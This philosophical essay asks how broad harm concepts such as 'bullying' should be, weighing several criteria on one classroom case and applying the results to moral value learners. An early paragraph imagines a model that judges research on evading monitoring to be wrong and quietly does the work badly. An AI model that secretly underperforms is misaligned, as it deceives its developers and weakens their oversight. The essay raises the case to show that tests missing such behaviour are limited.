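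Developers have written rules against moralising. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026) counts lecturing people who have not asked for moral advice as a form of over-caution, along with refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, tells them not to be preachy or condescending. It also warns against the opposite error of excusing people, by telling models not to flatter users or simply agree with them.

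These rules mostly concern what a model says, which can differ from what it has concluded. A rule against unrequested moral advice spares many innocent people a lecture, but it could leave some victims without help. Suppose a woman asks how to stop her phone from sharing her location and mentions that her husband gets angry whenever she turns sharing off. If she has no concept of coercive control, she is unlikely to ask whether he is doing something wrong, so a model that comments only when asked probably won't tell her. It could instead ask whether she feels safe.

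A model's moral verdicts could also affect its work without appearing in its answers. Suppose a developer asks a model to help teach another model to evade its monitoring programs, to find weaknesses in those programs. The model classes the research as wrong and does it badly without telling the developer. Whether people call that verdict a false alarm or a hit would depend on whether they think the research is necessary or too dangerous. A test that counted only open refusals would not detect the verdict or its effect on the work.

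## Whether any criterion fixes how broad a harm concept should be

The error rates researchers report for language models depend on whose verdicts they treat as correct. Some disputes about verdicts end once everyone knows the facts, but others continue because people disagree about how broadly a word such as "bullying" should apply. Philosophers have proposed several criteria that might settle how broad such a word should be, and a small case is enough to test them.

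Suppose Nina tells her classmate Ruth that Ruth's painting looks like something Nina's little brother would paint. Nina means it as a compliment, but Ruth is hurt and says little all afternoon. The girls are equally popular, and nothing like this has happened between them before. Has Nina bullied Ruth?

She has not by the definition of the 1970s, which required repetition, intent and a difference in power. People have since loosened all three requirements, as Xiao and colleagues describe, but official definitions have changed less:

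- UNESCO's *Ending school bullying* cites an agreed international definition that required both repetition and an imbalance of power.
- The *National definition of bullying for Australian schools* rules out single incidents and fights between equals.
- UNESCO Chair on Bullying and Cyberbullying's *School Bullying, An Inclusive Definition* (2024) says only that bullying is "often repeated" and accepts that some children bully without meaning to, but it keeps the imbalance of power.
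- CCYP's *Anti Bullying Rapid Review* (2025), a submission from South Australia's commissioner for children, wants to keep all three requirements.

Nina's remark is not bullying by any of these definitions, but someone could propose a broader one that includes it. Weighing the harm from misses against the harm from false alarms would not show whether the broader definition was right, because we can't count misses until we know which cases are bullying.

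### Matching a real kind of wrong

Moral realists hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks. A realist might say that a harm concept has the right breadth when it covers all and only the members of a real moral kind. People were mistaken when they classed whales as fish, and people who call Nina's remark bullying might be mistaken in the same way.

However, the abuse of power and a lack of consideration for other people's feelings could both be real kinds. Nina's remark isn't bullying if the word should match the first, but it probably is if the word should match the second.

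Some kinds also depend on us. Sawyer, in *Kinds of Kinds*, contrasts hydrogen, whose atoms have one proton whatever we decide, with the kind "criminal", which changes with the law. Sleeping rough was a crime throughout the United Kingdom after 1824, but stopped being one in Scotland in 1982. She also cites a classification on which racism does not depend on anyone's attitude to it. Bullying seems closer to racism than to crime, since children presumably tormented one another long before anyone defined bullying. The tormenting is therefore real, but we cannot tell from this where bullying ends and mere thoughtlessness begins.

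In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, the philosopher Matti Eklund (2026) raises a deeper problem. He imagines a community whose word "ought" guides action just as ours does but applies to different acts. He writes their concept as "ought*". They may know what they ought* to do as well as we know what we ought to do. In that case, both communities know truths, but different ones.

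Eklund's examples are very general concepts, but the problem also arises for narrower ones. Suppose a neighbouring community condemns and punishes "bullying*", which covers any hurtful remark. If Nina makes a single hurtful remark to Ruth, we can truly say that she did not bully Ruth, and they can truly say that she bullied* her. If we claim that people ought to use our concept, they can reply that people ought* to use theirs. If we instead cite a plain fact about our concept, such as that it picks out the treatment most likely to cause depression, they can ask why that fact should decide what to condemn.

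Eklund does not think this troubles every realist. A "mere" realist can simply accept that there are objective facts about both bullying and bullying*. An "ardent" realist thinks that reality itself favours one set of concepts. Only ardent realism could fix a single breadth, because mere realism allows each community's concept to pick out its own real kind.

One reply open to ardent realists is that a concept's role in guiding action determines what it refers to, so the two communities mean the same thing and at least one of them is wrong about it. Eklund doubts this, partly because leading theories of reference also appeal to other factors, such as what causes people to use a word. In *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, McPherson (2018) argues that ardent realists can answer Eklund without this claim.

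In *How to choose normative concepts*, Lau (2022) thinks realists' best hope is to find out what it is for a concept to be privileged, much as chemists found out that water is H2O without changing the subject or assuming what they set out to prove. He sees no decisive argument against finding such a definition, but he thinks the prospects are bleak. For example, if a capricious god had made it impossible for us to use any other concepts, ours would be special, but not in a way that justified using them. Lau suggests that realists may have to accept that our concepts are privileged without explaining why.

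Even if one of these replies works, it would show only that a right breadth exists, not what it is, so it would not help someone decide whether to include Nina's remark. Realists can fairly answer that it matters more whether Nina did anything wrong. If both communities agree that she should have been a little more careful, they disagree only about how to classify a small fault.

### Doing the concept's job

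Many philosophers hold that a concept, like a tool, is adequate to the extent that it fulfils its functions. Marchiori (2025) sets out this view, called functionalism, in *Conceptual affordances*. On this view, "bullying" should be as broad as its function requires. It should cover what happened to Ruth if its function is to help teachers identify children who need comforting, but not if its function is to identify children who need protection from a continuing threat.

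So we first need to know which function matters. *The good, the bad and the insignificant* (Jorem 2022) takes a concept's function to be something people use it for, but people use "bullying" for many things, not all of them good. According to the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2021), some people stretch the word to suppress speech, relying on the disapproval it already carries. Marchiori reports a recent trend towards deciding case by case which function should count. That is sensible, but whoever decides needs some other reason for preferring one function.

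O'Madagain (2019), in *Epistemic Injustice at the Conceptual Level*, argues that a concept's role in shaping beliefs always comes first, because every use of a concept affects what we believe. We want beliefs that are reliable and informative. Reliable generalisations require homogeneous concepts, whose members resemble one another, while informative ones require inclusive concepts, which have many members. Astronomers at first classed Pluto as a planet, despite its oddness, because a category with a single member would have supported no generalisations. After they found Eris and other similar bodies, they could move Pluto into a new category and make "planet" more homogeneous.

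The same reasoning seems to count against including Nina's remark. Suppose that 100 of a school's 1,000 pupils endure repeated abuse from someone more powerful, and 30% of them become depressed. Another 600 suffer only an occasional slight, and 300 suffer neither. In both groups, 8% become depressed. If only the abuse counts as bullying, bullied pupils are almost four times as likely as the others to become depressed. If slights count too, the rate among bullied pupils falls to about 11%, only 1.4 times the rate among the rest. A teacher who relied on the broad concept would worry too much about Ruth or too little about the abused pupils.

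However, O'Madagain's measure of homogeneity depends on a list of features. He divides the number of features that a concept's members share by the number on which they differ. Suppose the list has eight features. Cases of bullying in the narrow sense are all unwelcome, hurtful, repeated, intended and aimed at someone weaker, but they differ in whether they are physical, online or in front of others. If Nina's remark also counts as bullying, the only features that all the cases share are "unwelcome" and "hurtful".

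| Features on the list | Narrow concept | Concept that includes Nina's remark |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67 | 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 |
| All except repetition, intent and power | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |

With the shorter list, both concepts are equally homogeneous, so the broader one scores higher because it includes more. Someone who thinks intent doesn't matter will leave it off the list, and the measure will favour the breadth she already preferred. O'Madagain says what an observer can perceive determines what goes on the list. That works quite well for wings and beaks, but nobody can simply see whether Nina meant to be unkind.

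He also thinks we should defer to people who know a subject best, as a patient defers to a doctor about rheumatism. In his view, people who have suffered racism or sexism know more about it than people who have not. Similarly, we might ask children about bullying. The Conversation's *Can you unintentionally bully someone?* describes a Canadian study of children and young people in which 92% mentioned aggressive behaviour when they defined bullying, even if it happened only once. Only 26% mentioned a difference in power, 6% repetition and 1.7% intent. Deferring to them would drop the requirement of repetition, but it probably wouldn't make Nina's clumsy compliment bullying, since the compliment wasn't aggressive. Children who didn't mention intent may also have taken it for granted.

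O'Madagain's account is better at ruling breadths out. A concept of racism that included flying kites would be useless for understanding racism, whatever the purpose. He also mentions the American government's attempt to exclude waterboarding from "torture" to avoid accusations of breaking international conventions. He argues that a concept should help us form reliable and informative beliefs before it serves any other purpose, which is a good reason to reject a definition someone chose for their own convenience. But many definitions of "bullying", some broader than others, pass this test.

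### Reducing injustice

The philosopher Sally Haslanger suggests we ask which concept would best serve legitimate goals, above all fighting injustice, and calls such a project ameliorative. Eklund's *Conceptual Engineering in Philosophy* discusses her best-known example, a proposed definition of "woman". On this definition, a woman is someone whom others systematically subordinate and single out for this treatment because of real or imagined bodily features they associate with a female's role in reproduction. Using this concept is supposed to draw attention to the subordination and so help end it.

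By this criterion, a harm concept should have whatever breadth would most reduce injustice. The UNESCO Chair's definition of bullying takes a somewhat similar approach, tracing the imbalance of power to norms in schools and in society, including prejudice against disabled pupils. Under the criterion, Nina's remark to an equal would not count. If Ruth had a disability that affected her drawing, and other pupils often mocked her for it, a similar remark might count even if Nina meant no harm and made it only once.

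To apply the criterion, we need to know what a broader concept would do. It might lead teachers to notice hierarchies they had overlooked, or divert their attention to trivial complaints. Researchers could find out which. But they could not find out by experiment whether a slight between equals is an injustice at all, and that is part of the disagreement over Nina's remark.

The criterion can also exclude serious wrongs. If bullying requires an unjust hierarchy, a pupil who deliberately torments an equal for a year is not bullying them. Katharine Jenkins raised a similar objection to Haslanger's definition of "woman", which seems to leave out trans women. Eklund thinks that objection is mainly about the label, since Haslanger could have given her concept a new name. Haslanger regards the choice of word as a practical and sometimes political question. But a new name for bullying that rests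 on unjust hierarchies would leave open how broad "bullying" itself should be.

If they kept the word "bullying" but changed its meaning, calling Nina's remark bullying would not show that she had done what people condemned under the old meaning. Eklund compares one use of redefinition to claiming that a dog has five legs if we call its tail a leg.

Haslanger's defenders can reply that no definition is neutral. A rule that bullying must be intentional makes it harder for some children to get help, whether or not the people who wrote it had justice in mind. An ameliorative definition at least has a stated aim, which other people can dispute. This is a good reason to consider justice when choosing how broad a concept should be, but people who disagree about what justice requires will still choose different breadths.

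### Defining harm

A definition of harm might set the limits of the concept. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. He applied this only to adults, so suppose that Nina and Ruth are colleagues at an art college. Mill connected harm with certain interests that law or common understanding ought to treat as rights. He allowed that an act can hurt other people, or show them too little consideration, without violating anyone's rights. He thought that other people may then express disapproval, but the law should not intervene. If Nina has done anything wrong, it is presumably of this kind.

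The philosopher Joel Feinberg made the idea more precise in *Harm to Others* (1984), where he defined harm, for the purposes of criminal law, as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. On his fuller account, Nina harms Ruth only if all of the following are true:

- Nina acts with the aim of setting back Ruth's interests, or with too little care about the risk of doing so.
- She has no adequate justification or excuse.
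- Her act sets back Ruth's interests.
- It also violates Ruth's rights.

This list includes none of the three traditional requirements for bullying. A single act can be harmful, as can an act against an equal or a careless act with no intent to harm. But a few hours of hurt feelings don't normally set back a person's interests, and it is hard to believe that anyone has a right never to hear a clumsy compliment. Feinberg's definition therefore implies that Nina did not harm Ruth.

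The verdict is clear, but it does not settle how broad "bullying" should be. Theft is a harm but not bullying, so the definition sets at most an outer limit on what counts as bullying. The definition also relies on prior views about rights and interests. Someone who thinks that colleagues have a right to considerate treatment, and an interest in feeling at ease at work, could fully accept Feinberg's definition and still conclude that Nina did harm Ruth.

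Whether an act counts as harm can depend on what counts as an interest, as a case in *Can there be bullying without a bully?* (Fairbairn, 2010) shows. A man who supervised swimmers with intellectual disabilities arranged mirrors so that he could watch them undress. They never found out and felt no distress. Fairbairn calls the man a sexual abuser but says that nobody was abused. A follower of Feinberg could say that the man set back the swimmers' interest in privacy, whether or not they knew what he did, or that he committed a wrong that harmed nobody. Feinberg's definition permits either answer, and someone who had never thought of privacy as an interest would not learn to do so from the definition.

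Feinberg's defenders can say that he wanted to limit what the criminal law may forbid, not to settle such questions. He divided a vague dispute about harm into smaller disputes about interests, excuses and rights. This may make it easier for people who disagree about Nina to say which of these they disagree about, but the definition doesn't help them resolve that disagreement.

### Agreeing on a definition

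If people cannot discover the right breadth, perhaps they can choose it together. Under a procedural criterion, the right breadth is the one people agree on through a fair procedure, in which everyone affected has a say and nobody can impose a decision on the others.

The UNESCO Chair's definition came from a procedure of roughly this kind. A scientific committee made recommendations in 2020, and a working group presented a draft at a conference in Stockholm the next year. An enlarged group considered the delegates' comments and agreed on the final wording in Paris in June 2023. Since the wording requires an imbalance of power, it excludes Nina's remark. The procedure produced a fairly definite breadth without anyone having to assume at the outset whether remarks like Nina's were bullying.

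But somebody had to decide who would take part. The group's 14 listed members were mostly academic researchers, with others from UNESCO, UNICEF and a Swedish organisation called FRIENDS. None took part as a pupil. The Canadian study suggests that children might have given less weight to repetition. If pupils should have had votes, we also need to know how many, compared with teachers or parents.

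How a group combines its members' views can also change the result, even when everyone has an equal vote. Suppose the three members of a panel agree that bullying must be unwelcome and hurtful but disagree about what else it requires.

| | Requires repetition | Requires intent | Requires a power difference | Is Nina's remark bullying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | No | No | No |
| Second member | No | Yes | No | No |
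| Third member | No | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | No | No | No |

If the panel votes on each requirement separately, it rejects all three by two votes to one. Its definition then covers anything unwelcome and hurtful, including Nina's remark. But if it votes directly on Nina's remark, it decides unanimously that the remark is not bullying. Both procedures seem fair, and neither is obviously the right one.

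People might also agree on the wrong answer. In 1974, a panel of employers and officials might have agreed that Carmita Wood had left her job for personal reasons. A defender of the procedural criterion would say that such a panel was unfair because it excluded women like Wood. But women could have taken part and still lacked words for what they wanted to object to. If the criterion instead refers to what everyone would agree on with full information and enough time, nobody can hold that discussion, and each side will predict that everyone would agree with it.

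In *The Standards Problem in Conceptual Engineering*, the philosopher Cheryl Misak (2024) offers a better defence of hearing from everyone. She asks how we can judge proposals to revise a concept when people disagree about what they need from it. One of her answers is that a concept has to stand up to everybody's experience, especially that of people whom others have ignored. Someone who refuses to consider that experience is not really trying to find out the truth. On this view, wide consultation makes errors easier to find, but agreement does not by itself make a definition right. That seems a more plausible role for consultation. The school should hear from both Ruth and Nina, though they may agree about what happened and still disagree about whether it was bullying.

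### Different breadths for different purposes

None of these criteria selects a single breadth without a further judgement about which kind, function, injustice, interest or procedure matters. Some breadths may still be better than others. Pluralists hold that a concept can have a range of acceptable breadths, and that the best one depends on the purpose. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz argues in *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025) that vague or even conflicting concepts are sometimes what we need.

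A school, for example, might use the word "bullying" for several purposes.

| Purpose | What bullying might require | Does Nina's remark count? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing rates between schools | Hurtful treatment at least as often as an agreed minimum | No |
| Punishing a pupil | Deliberate or reckless misuse of power | No |
| Protecting a pupil from a continuing threat | A power difference, and harm that is likely to recur | No |
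| Choosing which pupils to check on | Unwelcome treatment that has hurt someone | Yes |

The repetition requirement can take different forms in different rows. Under the UNESCO Chair's definition, posting one harmful picture online can be bullying if other people are very likely to share it. A researcher counting incidents may record a single event, but a teacher protecting the victim has reason to treat it as ongoing.

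Fairbairn also separates helping from blaming. He describes a manager who gives a colleague unpleasant duties and impossible deadlines but lacks the empathy to see how this affects him. Fairbairn thinks it makes sense to say the colleague is bullied even though the manager is not a bully. The employer should help the colleague and change how the manager behaves, whether or not it blames her.

An Australian government review takes a similar approach. Its report, which the Department of Education published in October 2025, places bullying on a continuum of harmful behaviour. It recommends that schools make a reasonable effort to respond to any such behaviour within two school days, whether or not it fits a definition of bullying. A teacher could then comfort Ruth and have a quiet word with Nina without first deciding what to call the remark.

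One danger of pluralism is that people may pick a purpose to get the verdict they want. The government lawyers who narrowed "torture" had a purpose too. Queloz contrasts helpful clarification with "conceptual gerrymandering", a term taken from redrawing electoral districts to favour one party. Pluralists can guard against this danger by requiring people to state their purpose before they know whom a definition will favour, and to define a harm equally broadly for friends and opponents. They can also insist that a verdict reached for one purpose does not carry over to another. If a teacher writes down "bullying" so that someone will check on Ruth, the head teacher should not use the note as grounds for suspending Nina.

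A second difficulty is that people need to understand one another. CCYP wants one definition for schools, workplaces and sports clubs, and parents who hear that their child is a bully are unlikely to ask which of the uses in the table the school meant. Separate names can sometimes help, but finer concepts have their own risks. Where people have to share one word, they may reasonably settle on a breadth that is not ideal for any single purpose.

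Pluralism also leaves some disputes unresolved, because people can disagree about which purposes are legitimate. But they often agree more about purposes than about which words apply. Nina's parents and Ruth's may argue fiercely about whether the remark was bullying, even though they all want Ruth to feel better and don't want Nina expelled.

### What this leaves a learner to do

If the best breadth varies with the purpose, a moral value learner could estimate how often the treatment occurred, whether it was deliberate, whether there was a difference in power and how much it hurt. It should not reduce these estimates to a single score for "bullying". A school could then apply the Australian definition to them, and a researcher could apply another. The people who label the training examples would need to record these features too.

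A learner needs to estimate how serious a wrong is separately from what kind of wrong it is. By the Australian definition, a boy who breaks a classmate's arm in a single attack has not bullied him, while a boy who mocks a weaker classmate's shoes every day for a month has. The attack is much worse. A learner that treated "not bullying" as "not serious" would badly underestimate it. If the learner treated every case of bullying as equally serious, it would exaggerate the mildest ones.

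The learner should also distinguish doubt about the facts from disagreement about the concept. Suppose it gives two cases a score of 0.6. In the first, there is a 60% chance that a pupil has threatened a younger boy every day for a month, which everyone would call bullying. In the second, everyone knows what the pupil did, but only 60% of the people consulted would call it bullying. Talking to witnesses can help a teacher settle the first case, but for the second she needs to know which definition applies and why people disagree. The 60% may also hide a difference between groups, for instance if most pupils call it bullying and most teachers do not.

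Finally, people should be able to revise the concept. The Australian review recommends that schools review their anti-bullying policies in 2027 and regularly afterwards. Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), in *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, list four options for anyone who finds a defect in a concept: live with the defect, or improve, replace or abandon the concept. Improving or replacing a concept is easier if the learner has kept a record of features, because its operators can sort old cases by the new definition without relabelling them all.

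But operators should not let the learner follow every change in how people use the word, because it would absorb careless uses along with good ones. A better reason to revise a definition is a specific case that it handles badly, such as the picture that one pupil posts online once and hundreds of others share.

### What would still be an error

Even if pluralism allows several definitions of bullying, some verdicts are wrong under all of them. A learner misses a wrong if it describes years of deliberate cruelty to a weaker child as "not bullying", and raises a false alarm if it calls an honest, polite disagreement "bullying". It can also be wrong about what happened, exaggerate how serious it was, or use a definition suited to checking on pupils when the question is whom to punish. If it calls a remark bullying when a boy makes it but not when a girl makes it in the same circumstances, at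 least one verdict is wrong, even if either would have been acceptable alone.

Anyone counting errors in cases near the boundary has to state the definition they are using. Suppose a learner judges 100 cases. Thirty are bullying on every acceptable definition, 50 are not bullying on any, and the other 20 depend on the definition. The learner labels as bullying 27 of the 30 clear cases, 4 of the 50 clear non-cases and 12 of the 20 disputed ones.

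| Definition | Misses | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest acceptable | 3 | 16 | 19 |
| Broadest acceptable | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Errors on every acceptable definition | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Seven of these verdicts are wrong under every acceptable definition. The number of other errors depends on the definition, as does whether the learner mainly under-names or over-names. Reporting only the first row would suggest that the learner was much too ready to condemn, while reporting only the second would suggest that it missed too much.

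These counts cover only the concepts the learner already has. It could apply an acceptable definition of every harm on its list and still miss a wrong that fits none of them, just as the wrong done to Carmita Wood fit no recognized harm in 1974.
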